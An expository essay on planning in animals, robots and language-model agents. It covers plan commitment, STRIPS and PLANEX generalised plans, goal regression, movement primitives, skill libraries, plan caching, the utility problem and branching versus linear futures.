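The heath sand-wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, returns to each nest some days after laying an egg and inspects it before bringing more food. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered caterpillars to wasps at different points in this cycle. Just before the inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar, but just after it, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 accepted. The inspection is a different visit from the one in Fabre's test, but the result shows that a wasp's next action can depend on what she has just found.

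According to the University of Exeter, Jeremy Field's research group found that digger wasps can also remember up to nine nests at once and feed their young in order of age. If a larva has died, the mother lays a new egg and moves that nest to the back of the queue. If a nest received a larger caterpillar, she waits longer before bringing it more food and feeds her other offspring in the meantime. Only 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries went to another wasp's nest.

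Such behaviour is too flexible for a single stored sequence, but it doesn't show that the wasp plans. A next-step agent with a good memory could follow a rule such as "feed the oldest larva that is due for food" without representing any future feeding, and Field says that nobody yet knows how the wasps do it. The digger wasp is a poor example of an agent with a linear stored plan because its behaviour is closed-loop and may not involve a plan.

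### Committing to a plan

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that an agent with limited computing power shouldn't reconsider its plans at every step, even though plans go out of date. Deliberation takes time, and the world may change in the meantime, perhaps in ways that undermine the assumptions the agent is reasoning from. Even early planning programs that could replan assumed that the world would not change while they did so.

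Bratman and colleagues think that a plan saves an agent work by giving it a definite problem to solve and by removing options from consideration. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there, but needn't consider options that would make her miss it. In their proposed design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans before the agent weighs them. The filter has to take little computation compared with deliberation, or it would save no work. An override mechanism lets through some conflicting options, such as those that promise a large saving.

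A plan can be useful without listing every action. An agent may decide to buy a book without yet deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay. Bratman and colleagues recommend such partial plans because an agent can't foresee the distant future well enough for detailed plans to be worth making.

Their example is a robot called Rosie, which repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to fix a faulty display, but finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here, because turning the contrast up is far cheaper than replacing the tube. In another case, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. After a long comparison, Rosie concludes that repair is slightly better than replacement, but the comparison takes more time than it saves. Rosie would have done better to replace the tube and go on to the next job.

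If an agent loses c by reconsidering, and has a probability p of making a change that gains g, reconsidering is worthwhile when p × g is greater than c. But the agent would often have to deliberate to find out p and g. Bratman and colleagues add that if an agent could somehow deliberate only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it wouldn't need to deliberate at all. It could just take the new option whenever it felt the urge to think.

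One objection is that an agent may keep a commitment after the reasons for it are gone. Suppose the bridge robot has committed to Route B and then hears at the fork that workmen have added 8 steps to it. If the robot's filter discards Route A because it conflicts with the plan, the robot ends with −4 points, whereas switching would have earned 5 on average. Bratman and colleagues accept that this will happen. They call an agent bold when it ignores an option that conflicts with its plan and cautious when it reconsiders. They say that designers can make wrongly ignored options rarer only by risking more needless reconsideration, and vice versa.

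Their argument is a good case for some commitment to plans in any agent that needs a lot of time or computation to deliberate. How strongly the agent should commit depends on how fast its world changes and how much time or computation it needs to reconsider. A robot that could compare its two routes in a millisecond would have little reason to keep following one without reconsidering.

### Language models that plan first

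Most agents built on language models choose one step at a time. In the usual design, called ReAct, the model receives a record of the task so far and writes a thought and an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an alternative called Plan & Execute, in which the model first splits the task into subtasks and a ReAct-style agent then carries out each one. The order of the subtasks is fixed, but within each subtask the agent still chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

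Agents that write out every action in advance are rarer. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, knew of no established web agent that did so, and built one. They hoped that sticking to a plan would help with context drift, in which an agent gradually loses track of its original goal during a long task. They compared it with a step-by-step agent on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The step-by-step agent stayed closer to the routes people had taken and succeeded at 38% of the tasks. The full-plan agent did better on technical measures such as element accuracy, where it scored 89%. If a page differs from what the plan assumed, the full-plan agent either fails or has to plan again from the beginning, which is the weakness Pollock described.

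An agent may not follow a plan it has written. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans, gave the plans to a ReAct agent and checked whether it carried out the steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent using the model Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. Agents followed their plans more often on WebArena, between 42% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. A written plan is therefore weak evidence of what such an agent will do, especially many steps ahead.

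Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, so Oota and colleagues also tested programs that enforce the kind of plan the model has chosen. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. These gains don't show that a single fixed sequence is best. The best method on ALFWorld was a search that writes several plans, carries out each one and keeps the run that a judge rates highest. On the software tasks, the best method divided the work into subgoals and gave them to separate workers. Carrying out several plans and keeping the best requires a task that the agent can start again, so it wouldn't help a robot behind a locked door.

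*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics (2026)* proves that an agent acting step by step can match or exceed the success rate of the same model planning everything beforehand, because the step-by-step agent could always draft a whole plan first and then follow it. The experiments used 40 solvable tasks, and one inapplicable action ended an attempt. Neither asking the model to sketch subgoals before planning nor having a critic review each action made a statistically significant difference compared with the simplest version of each approach, but with only 40 tasks, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

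### Robots that act in chunks

Many robots now use a compromise between single steps and full plans. Their control network takes in camera images and outputs a short sequence of movements, called a chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then looks again and computes another. Control is open-loop within a chunk, because new images don't affect the robot's movements until it computes the next one. The robot doesn't store chunks for later use.

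Tony Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that choosing many movements at once can help a robot that learns by imitating people. Such a robot makes small errors, which take it into situations that its teachers never demonstrated, where it makes larger ones. Choosing 100 movements at once gives it far fewer occasions to go wrong. In simulated two-armed tasks, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, which last two seconds at 50 movements per second. Longer chunks did slightly worse, which Zhao and colleagues attributed partly to the robot's inability to react.

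With large networks, a robot may also have to pause between chunks while the network computes. In 2025 Kevin Black and colleagues introduced a method that computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. It holds fixed the movements that the robot will make before the computation finishes, and fits the rest of the new chunk to them. The robot faces much the same difficulty as Lashley's pianist, whose next notes have to be ready before the sound of the last one can have any effect. The method keeps the robot moving smoothly, but for a short time the robot cannot react to changes. If someone moves a cup just after the robot's reach for it has been fixed, the hand keeps heading for the old place until a new chunk takes over.

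## Plans with parameters that carry over to new situations

The list of moves that takes the bridge robot along Route B works from only one starting point. If the robot starts a step further back, it makes every turn too early. A parametrised plan avoids this by leaving slots open for details such as which door, which box or how far to move. Binding the plan means filling those slots to suit the current situation. Similarly, a soup recipe that says "bring the stock to the boil" leaves the cook to supply the stock and the pan.

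Robots have had such plans since the early 1970s. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the system that controlled Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The system could work out a plan, generalise it, store it and reuse it for a different task. Today's standard language for describing planning problems descends from the way its planning program, STRIPS, represented actions.

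### Fetching a box

In the main example, the robot is in room R1 and has to get a box into that room. A box, BOX1, is in the next room, R2. Door D1 connects R1 and R2, and another door leads from R2 to R3.

STRIPS keeps a list of facts about the world. It describes each action by its preconditions (facts that must be true beforehand), a delete list (facts to remove afterwards) and an add list (facts to put in). Two actions are enough here:

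| | GOTHRU(d, r1, r2) | PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The robot goes through door d from room r1 to room r2 | The robot pushes object b through door d from r1 to r2 |
| Preconditions | Robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Robot in r1; b in r1; d connects r1 and r2 |
| Delete list | Whatever room the robot was in | Whatever rooms the robot and b were in |
| Add list | Robot in r2 | Robot in r2; b in r2 |

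STRIPS works backwards from the goal. No fact puts a box in R1, so it looks for an action whose add list could supply one and finds PUSHTHRU. To push BOX1 into R1, the robot has to be in R2 with the box. GOTHRU can add that fact, and its own preconditions are already true. The plan is therefore:

GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)

In harder problems, several actions could supply a missing fact, and STRIPS has to search through the alternatives. Storing the resulting plan could save repeating that search next time. But this particular plan is worth keeping only if BOX1 often ends up back in R2.

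### From constants to parameters

The obvious way to generalise the plan is to replace each constant with a variable:

GOTHRU(d, r1, r2), PUSHTHRU(b, d, r2, r1)

Fikes and colleagues rejected this for two reasons. First, the result can be too narrow. This version makes the robot bring the box back to the room it started from, through the same door, although neither action requires that. The robot could just as well go from one room to a second and push the box into a third:

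GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2), PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3)

Second, the result can be too broad. Suppose the second step were a special push that only moves boxes from R2 to R1. The first step would then have to end in R2, and replacing R2 with a variable would let the robot walk into rooms where it couldn't do the second step.

Their procedure first makes the plan too general and then restricts it. It replaces every occurrence of a constant in the starting facts with its own parameter, even where the same constant occurs twice, and does the same for the slots of the actions. The box example begins with 17 parameters. The program then repeats STRIPS's proofs that each action's preconditions were true, using parameters in place of constants. It merges two parameters if a proof works only when they are the same, and puts a constant back if a proof works only with that constant.

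The program merges two parameters only when the plan depends on their being the same. PUSHTHRU requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, so the room the robot enters and the room containing the box become a single parameter. The proofs don't require the robot's starting room to be the box's destination, so those stay separate even though they were the same room in the original plan.

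Generalising a plan can also create errors that the original didn't have. For example, a plan might push one box to one place and another box to another place. If both box parameters were filled by the same box, the program would conclude that it ends up in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues therefore add the condition that the first box is still where the robot left it only if the second box is a different one.

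### The triangle table

The system stores the general plan in what Fikes and colleagues call a triangle table, which shows what each step needs and where it comes from. For the box plan, it looks like this:

| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for step 1, GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2) | Robot in r1; d1 connects r1 and r2 | | |
| Needed for step 2, PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3) | b in r2; d2 connects r2 and r3 | Robot in r2 | |
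| Needed for the goal | | | b in r3 |

A tail of the plan is everything from some step onwards. The facts a tail needs are in the row for its first step and all the rows below it, in the columns for what came before that step. Fikes and colleagues call these facts a kernel. The kernel for the tail that begins with the push is that the box and the robot are both in r2, however the robot got there, and that d2 leads to r3.

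A program called PLANEX uses the table to carry out the plan. It first fills the slots that the goal determines and leaves the others open. It then runs the linear plan in a closed loop. Before each step, it checks the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the goal is true, it stops. Otherwise it finds the shortest tail whose kernel is true and carries out the first step of that tail. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to replan.

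This one rule lets the robot skip steps, repeat them or replan. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, traced how an early version would handle a task in which several things go wrong. The robot has to bring three boxes together, and its plan starts with going to the first box and pushing it to the second. These two boxes are already side by side, but the robot has the wrong location for the first one. On the way there, it bumps into a box it didn't know about, photographs it and adds it to its facts. The same kernel is still true, so PLANEX repeats the step, and the robot takes a route around the obstacle. It finds nothing where it expected the first box, so it takes another picture and corrects its facts. PLANEX then skips the push and sends the robot to the next room for the third box. The door is closed, which makes every kernel false. STRIPS supplies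 a five-step detour through another room, and PLANEX finishes with the last step of the original plan.

However, PLANEX does not count its attempts. If a step failed and left the robot's facts unchanged, PLANEX would choose the same step again, and could keep repeating it like the wasp in Wooldridge's story.

The 1972 version could also rebind steps. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that is about to push a box to a window, so that it can climb up and close the window, when it finds another box already there. The goal specifies only the window, so the slot for the box is still open. PLANEX puts the new box in it, and the robot climbs up. Shakey couldn't close windows, but it did rebind a plan in a real run. It was crossing one room to reach another when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX found a different set of rooms and doors that fitted the same plan and sent the robot through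 a fourth room, so STRIPS didn't have to make a new plan.

Fikes and colleagues gave the system five problems in sequence to test whether stored plans also saved planning time. The system generalised its plan for each problem and could use that plan on the next.

| Problem | Time without stored plans (min:s) | Time with stored plans (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then leave the room | 3:05 | 3:05 |
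| 2. The same, starting from an adjacent room | 9:42 | 3:54 |
| 3. Go through a second room and a closed door into a third | 7:03 | 6:34 |
| 4. Enter a room and push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 |
| 5. Pass through four rooms, opening a door, and push together two pairs of boxes | Not solved | 9:13 |

The system could use parts of a stored plan as well as the whole. For problem 2, it used the last two steps of the first plan to get the robot into the right room, then ran the entire plan. For problem 3, it cut the box-pushing out of a stored plan and kept the walking.

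Fikes and colleagues designed this sequence to show the different uses of stored plans, so it is a favourable case, and the savings on problem 3 were small. Problem 5 is more impressive because its 11-step plan was well beyond what STRIPS could find from scratch. Another sequence of eight problems ended with a 19-step plan for fetching three boxes from three rooms.

### Goal regression and Moose

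The calculation behind a kernel later became known as goal regression. It takes a set of facts g that should be true after an action a, and gives the facts that must be true before it:

regr(g, a) = (g − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

The formula removes from the goal g whatever the action will supply and adds whatever the action needs. It applies only if the action deletes nothing in g. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a blog post named after the 1972 paper, explains that Christian Fritz worked out the connection between triangle tables and goal regression in a thesis.

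Regression would have helped the greedy robot in the bridge problem. It starts from the goal, which is to be at the depot. Crossing the bridge achieves this, but requires the robot to be at the bridge and the bridge to be down. Going through the door gets the robot to the bridge, but requires it to be at the fork first. So for this route to work, the robot must be at the fork with the bridge down. The robot can check this condition before it goes through the locking door, while it can still choose Route B.

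A planner called Moose turns this calculation into general rules. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, explain it with a robot in a kitchen that has to bring in a cake from the backyard. The shortest plan is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, go to the kitchen and put the cake down. Moose regresses the goal through these steps, starting with the last:

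1. Before putting the cake down, the robot must be in the kitchen holding it.
2. Before going to the kitchen, it must be in the backyard holding the cake.
3. Before picking the cake up, it must be in the backyard with the cake and have a free hand.
4. Before going to the backyard, it must be in the kitchen with a free hand, and the cake must be in the backyard.

There is also a dog in the kitchen, but no step depends on it, so Moose leaves it out. Moose then replaces the objects with variables and gets four rules. Under the second rule, if the robot is at l1 holding x, and x should be at l2, the robot goes to l2 and puts x down. Each rule contains a parametrised plan of one to four steps. On a new problem, Moose looks for a rule that fits the present situation and a goal it hasn't achieved, trying the shortest plans first. It applies the rule and repeats the process until it has achieved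 every goal.

Moose replaces each object with one variable throughout, the simple method that Fikes and colleagues found too narrow. In the cake example, the robot starts in the room where the cake has to go, so the fourth rule applies only to robots that start at the destination. Moose makes up for this by learning from many examples, including some where the robot starts somewhere else.

Chen and colleagues trained Moose on small problems in eight domains, such as ferrying cars and delivering parcels, and tested it on 720 larger ones with a limit of 30 minutes each. Moose solved an average of 719.6 across repeated training runs, while LAMA, a leading planner that works out each problem from scratch, solved 558. In a domain where a robot moves balls between rooms, Moose learned from problems with three to five balls and solved problems with up to 48,500. Moose's plans were better than LAMA's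 in five domains and worse in three.

The eight domains suit this method because finding a solution in them is easy and only finding the shortest one is hard. Moose also handles goals one at a time, so it can fail when achieving one goal undoes another. Chen and colleagues checked how often this matters by pursuing goals one at a time, in random order, on problems from past planning competitions. The procedure gave a result for 1,184 problems and produced a valid plan for 590 of them. It failed on all 35 block-stacking problems and succeeded on all 150 elevator problems.

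### Movements with an adjustable goal

People sign their names in much the same way on a cheque and on a blackboard, although they use different muscles. In 1977 Marc Raibert wrote the same sentence with his right hand, his left hand, a pen held in his teeth and a pen taped to his foot. The handwriting was recognisably the same in every version.

Richard Schmidt had proposed an explanation in 1975, called schema theory, in which people store a general programme for a class of movements, such as throwing. The programme fixes the order and relative timing of the parts, and the person sets the overall speed and force each time. A schema is the learned rule that relates these settings to results. If so, varied practice should help people throw distances they haven't tried, because it gives them more examples from which to learn the rule.

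Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth tested this in 1978 by having children throw beanbags at a target. Eight-year-olds who had practised at 2 and 4 feet were more accurate at 3 feet than those who had practised only at 3 feet. Later experiments gave mixed results, and a 1990 review by van Rossum found the evidence for the benefit of varied practice unconvincing overall. Donald Gentner reanalysed data on typing and other skills in 1987 and found that when a movement slows down, its parts usually don't all lengthen in proportion. People evidently carry something over from one throw to another, but it is probably less rigid than Schmidt's programme.

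Roboticists have built a more exact version. In 2002 Auke Ijspeert, Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal introduced what became known as dynamic movement primitives. A common form of the equation, for a hand at position x moving at velocity v, is:

acceleration = K(g − x) − Dv + (g − x₀) f(s)

The first two terms act like a damped spring that pulls the hand towards the goal g. The function f, which the robot learns from a demonstration, gives the movement its shape. Because f depends on a clock variable s that runs down to zero, its influence fades and the hand comes to rest at the goal. The goal g is the plan's slot. When g changes, the robot stretches the learned shape to fit the new distance from the starting point x₀. Ijspeert and colleagues had a humanoid robot learn tennis strokes from a human demonstration and then aim them at different points.

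The stretching can badly distort the movement. Suppose a demonstrator lifts a cup 20 cm and puts it down 1 cm higher than where it started. If the robot then has to put it down 6 cm higher, the equation multiplies the whole vertical movement by six, and the cup rises 1.2 metres on the way. Peter Pastor and colleagues changed the equation in 2009 so that the shape no longer scales with the distance between the start and end points.

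### Skills learned from reward

A movement primitive adapts to every new goal by stretching the same movement. A robot can instead learn from reward how its movements should change with the goal. Bruno da Silva, George Konidaris and Andrew Barto did this in 2012 with a simulated arm that throws darts, where the slot is the position of the target. The arm first learns separate throws for a sample of targets. The program then fits a function that maps a target's position to settings for the arm's controller. For a new target, this function supplies a throw immediately, and a little practice can improve it. Targets that are close together may need quite different throws, so the program divides them into regions and fits a separate function in each.

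Da Silva and colleagues later used the method on iCub, a humanoid robot that learned to throw plastic balls at targets. A real robot can't practise thousands of throws, so they also used its misses. A throw that misses its target is still a correct example of how to hit the place where the ball landed.

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks in 2017 under the name hindsight experience replay. Their network, which takes the goal as an extra input, learned to make a robot arm push, slide and pick up objects. It chooses each movement from the current situation and the goal instead of following a stored plan, so it is a next-step agent with the goal as a parameter.

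### Skill libraries and plan caches

Agents built on language models have recently brought back stored plans on a large scale, in the form of skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for a kind of task, such as extracting data from company filings, and it often includes scripts and templates. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if the skill seems relevant. The slots are mostly implicit. For example, the instructions may mention "the input file", and the model has to work out which file that is.

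In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public and partner collections, then tested how much good ones help on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with skills written or chosen by experts, and all 18 combinations improved. The skills had to provide expertise for a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the particular task, so the gain comes from knowledge that transfers. Some of it might come from giving the model more text, which the experiment didn't control for, but more text alone doesn't seem to help much. The longest and most comprehensive skills raised success by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for shorter ones.

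When three of the agents had to write their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agents didn't open the skills they had written, and sometimes the skills contained errors stated with confidence. STRIPS could rely on its stored plans because it had proved that each one worked in its model of the world, but a language model that writes general advice before doing the task has no such proof.

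Another approach is to store plans only after they have worked. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a large, expensive model plans the first task of each kind. If the task succeeds, a program strips out names, numbers and other details, and stores the remaining template under a keyword such as "mean calculation". When a new task has the same keyword, a small, cheap model fills in the template.

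Across five sets of tasks, this cut costs by an average of 50.31% while keeping 96.61% of the accuracy of always using the large model. It also cut waiting time by 27.28% on the one set where that was measured. On GAIA, a set of varied research tasks, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell only from 37.58% to 36.97%. The small model planning by itself reached 19.39%, so the reused plans and occasional help from the large model nearly doubled its accuracy. Storing complete records of earlier runs worked less well than storing templates. On questions about company finances, accuracy was 72% with complete records and 85.5% with templates, because the small model struggled with the long, unfiltered records.

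The models in these experiments are no longer the best available. Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, and the strongest agent in *SkillsBench* ran on GPT-5.5. The gains may differ for newer models, because a skill helps less when a model can already carry out the procedure.

### Choosing a binding

An agent with a general plan still has to choose which objects fill its slots. A plan with 3 slots and 20 suitable objects for each has 20³ = 8,000 possible bindings. PLANEX handles this by keeping a tree of possible bindings and backing up when one fails, but it searches only for a binding that satisfies the plan's conditions, not for the best one.

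Suppose the bridge robot stores a single plan, "take route r to depot k", and someone tells it which depot to go to. It still has to choose between Route A, worth 5 points on average, and Route B, worth 4, which is the original bridge problem. If the robot imagines both journeys and compares them, it is comparing branching futures, even though it then carries out a linear plan. If it looks up a stored value for each route, it is relying on cached foresight. So even if we find that an agent uses parametrised plans, we can't tell which kind of agent it is until we know how it fills the slots.

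Binding a plan's parameters is often easy. A cook who needs a pan takes the nearest one that is big enough. The agent needs to compare futures mainly when several bindings are possible and their results differ in ways that matter to it but aren't immediately obvious.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

A stored plan can also fail in a new situation that meets all its listed conditions. Suppose the bridge robot learned to go through a door and over a bridge at a site where the bridge never moves. Its description of crossing wouldn't include the condition that the bridge is down, and regression can't carry back a condition missing from the description. The plan seems to apply at the fork, where there is a door, a bridge and a depot, but the robot gets stuck with probability 0.3. Pollock's point that nobody can list all the exceptions to a plan for feeding a cat applies even more to general plans,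 because they are used in places their authors never saw.

In Li and colleagues' tests, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed a needlessly elaborate procedure, some replaced a better method that the model would otherwise have used, and some directed the model to a tool it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues attribute all three problems to skills that present one procedure as the correct one without stating when it applies. They suggest that every skill state its limits and the resources it is likely to use, and offer a simpler fallback.

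Agents also follow skills only partly. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models on whether they opened the right skill, carried out its steps and avoided what it forbade. Scores ranged from 0, for an agent that never opened the skill, to 1, for a perfect one, and the best model scored 0.613. The paper also compared 779 runs in which an agent had opened a skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. Agents that scored below about 0.5 were less likely to complete the task than they were without skills. An agent that starts a prescribed procedure and then abandons it can end up with a worse result than if it had followed the skill fully or used its own approach throughout.

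Opening the right skill and ignoring the wrong one are separate abilities. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with some skill but didn't need it. The models that were best at using relevant skills tended to be worse at ignoring the unneeded skills in these tasks.

The same difficulty arises when a plan cache checks whether two tasks are alike. Zhang and colleagues required keywords to match exactly. When they accepted keywords that were more than 60% similar, the system reused plans for 64% of the finance questions, up from 46%, and the cost halved, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77%. Even exact matching may have lowered accuracy on these questions, since accuracy was 92% when the cache had room for only one plan, which the system hardly ever reused.

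### The utility problem

Every stored plan, even one that always works, gives the planner one more thing to consider on every problem, whether or not it helps. Fikes and colleagues warned in 1972 that a robot that never forgot its plans could be "swamped" by them. Their system deleted any plan that was contained in a longer one, which left two of the five plans from the timed sequence. They also suggested discarding plans that the robot rarely used, but hadn't tried it.

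Steven Minton studied this in the 1980s, and it became known as the utility problem. Minton's measure of a stored item's worth, per problem, is:

utility = (average saving when used × how often it is used) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a plan saves 60 seconds when the planner uses it, but the planner uses it in only one problem out of 50 and spends 2 seconds on every problem checking whether it applies. The plan's utility is 60/50 − 2 = −0.8 seconds per problem, so the planner would be faster without it, even though the plan is correct and sometimes very helpful.

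Minton's remedy, in 1985, was a planner that kept only the pieces of a plan that it used often or that solved an especially difficult part of a problem. In 1988 Shaul Markovitch and Paul Scott found that most of what their program had learned was correct but had negative value, and that deleting some of it at random could improve performance considerably.

Others replied that the planner could check its stored items faster. Robert Doorenbos showed in 1993 that the usual methods for matching rules slowed down as the number of rules grew, and introduced an improved one. With it, two systems learned more than 100,000 rules each without slowing down significantly. Zhang and colleagues' cache is also fast when large. Among a million entries, it finds an exact keyword in under 0.1 milliseconds and similar keywords in about 150 milliseconds. A language model needs seconds to plan, so for this kind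 of agent, wrong matches are a bigger concern than slow matching.

A third reply is to use stored plans to remove options. If a planner treats each stored plan as an extra action, it has more to search through. Moose can instead restrict another planner to the actions that its rules would take first. Chen and colleagues tried this with SymK, a planner that looks for the shortest plan. SymK solved 154 of 240 problems alone and about 183 with the rules. It did worse with them in only one of the eight domains, so the smaller search usually made up for the time spent checking rules. The rules might exclude the best plan, but Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, given enough training examples. In their tests, all the plans were optimal.

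Language-model agents have a version of the utility problem in which the main harm from a large library is more mistakes. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave models libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that they chose the right skill reliably until the library reached a certain size, then did much worse. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), accuracy in this experiment was about 97% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64 and 78% with 128. Skills with similar descriptions caused much of the trouble. Accuracy improved when the model chose a category first and then a skill within it.

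Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the decline came between one skill and ten, with little change up to 30, and that the usual error was to open no skill at all. The effect of library size may depend largely on how the agent looks for skills. In *SkillOps* (2026), one retrieval method's success rate fell from 42.7% to 35.9% as the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills. Another method, modelled on systems that follow the dependencies between skills, rose from the same 42.7% to 49.0%.

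## What makes a future branching

Once an agent has filled the slots of a parametrised plan, it has a single line of actions. For the bridge robot, no single line is worth more than the 5.0 points of Route A, so to do better the robot has to represent a branching future.

A fork is a choice branch if its continuations differ in what the agent does, and a chance branch if they differ in what the world does. At the start, the robot has three choice branches: take Route A, take Route B or read the board. If it takes Route A, it meets a chance branch at the bridge. Chance branches don't require real randomness. The bridge is already up or down when the robot arrives, but the robot doesn't know which, so it has to allow for both. Other agents' decisions, such as raising the bridge, are also chance branches from the robot's point of view.

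An agent that wants the highest average score has to value the two kinds of branch differently. At a choice branch, it takes the value of the best continuation, because it can choose that one. At a chance branch, it averages the values of the continuations, weighted by their probabilities. A robot that treated the position of the bridge as its own choice would value Route A at 8 points instead of 5.

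Some planning programs make this substitution deliberately. The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) calls it determinization. The planner replaces an action that has several possible results with several imaginary actions that have one result each. It can then use simpler methods designed for predictable worlds, but somebody has to check what happens when an action doesn't produce the result the plan assumed. The textbook also covers and/or search, which distinguishes choice branches from chance branches. A plan needs a continuation for only one option at a choice branch ("or"), but for every possible result at a chance branch ("and").

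### Branches in the search and branches in the plan

An agent may consider alternatives while it looks for a plan, and the plan it ends up with may contain alternatives. Neither implies the other:

| | The finished plan is a line | The finished plan has branches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent considers alternatives while planning | STRIPS | A robot that works out a contingent plan |
| The agent only carries out the plan | A robot with a route that somebody loaded into its memory | A pilot following an emergency checklist |

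STRIPS searches a tree but outputs only one sequence of actions. One sequence is enough because STRIPS assumes that every action has a single known result, so the tree branches only where the planner can choose between actions.

A contingent plan specifies one next action for each thing the agent might observe while carrying it out. The agent has therefore already made its choices, and the plan's remaining branches are chance branches, which the agent can't remove by deciding what to do.

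### Reading the board

The best plan in the bridge problem is contingent. The robot reads the board, then takes Route A if the bridge is down and Route B if it is up. Reading costs 1 point, so the robot ends with 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 points in one case and 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 in the other. On average the plan is worth

0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8

This is 0.8 points more than the best fixed plan. The gain comes from the order of two operations. A robot with a fixed plan averages over the positions of the bridge and then picks the route with the best average. A robot that looks before it chooses can pick the best route for each position, and averages afterwards. Leaving out the cost of reading, the two values are:

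- choosing before looking: max(0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2), 4) = 5.0
- choosing after looking: 0.7 × max(8, 4) + 0.3 × max(−2, 4) = 6.8

An average of maxima is never lower than the maximum of the averages, so free information can't lower the expected score of an agent that uses it well. Here the information is worth 1.8 points, so the robot should read the board whenever the penalty for reading it is smaller than that. The value is also the probability that the board changes what the robot does, multiplied by the points saved. The board changes the robot's route only when the bridge is up, which has a probability of 0.3, and taking Route B then saves 6 points, so the value is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

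The board is less useful when the robot is already fairly sure whether the bridge is up. If reading it loses the robot 1 point, reading is worthwhile only when the probability that the bridge is up is between 1/6 and 3/4. The robot should risk Route A below that range and take Route B above it, without reading the board in either case.

A robot that compares only fixed lines won't read the board, even if it always replans when it learns something, because within any single line reading only loses points. If it read the board, it would pick the right route and average 5.8 points. But none of its lines represents this later change of plan, so the robot scores the best line that begins with reading at only 4.0, which is 1.8 points too low. Even if reading lost no points, "read, then Route A" would only tie with Route A.

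A designer could add a bonus for finding things out. In this problem any bonus above 1 point would make the robot read, but the same bonus might make it read boards with no useful information. To set the bonus correctly, the designer would have to work out what the robot could do with each answer, which is the calculation the robot left out.

An agent can read the board without representing a branching future. The Q-learning robot described earlier had tried only the two routes. Suppose it also tries reading, and treats "at the fork, board shows down" and "at the fork, board shows up" as different situations. It learns that the best action is worth 8 in the first and 4 in the second. Its entry for reading settles near 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 5.8, and from then on it reads the board every time. It has stored a single number for reading and doesn't represent either answer before the board shows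 it.

### A tree is more than a set of lines

Compare two ways of deciding:

- Read the board, then choose between Route A and Route B.
- Choose between "read the board, then take Route A" and "read the board, then take Route B".

Choosing before reading and choosing after reading allow the same two sequences of actions, but choosing after reading is worth 5.8 points, compared with 4.0 for choosing before. A list of possible sequences leaves out when the agent chooses, and therefore what it knows by then.

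"*a*, then *b* or *c*" generally differs from "either *a* then *b*, or *a* then *c*". A standard example is a pair of drinks machines. The first takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. The second secretly disables either the tea button or the coffee button as it takes the coin. Over time, both machines produce the same two sequences, coin-tea and coin-coffee. But a customer who wants tea can always get it from the first machine, while the second sometimes leaves them with a dead tea button.

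A record of an agent's actions alone won't show whether it chose its second action before or after taking the first. To find out, an experimenter has to change something between the two actions, such as what the board shows, and see whether the second action changes too.

### Linear time and branching time

Computer scientists encountered the difference between having one future and having many when they began to prove things about programs that run at the same time. They use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In linear-time logic, each moment has one future, and a formula is true or false of a path, which is one complete run of the program. In branching-time logic, a moment may have many futures, and a formula is true or false of a state of the program.

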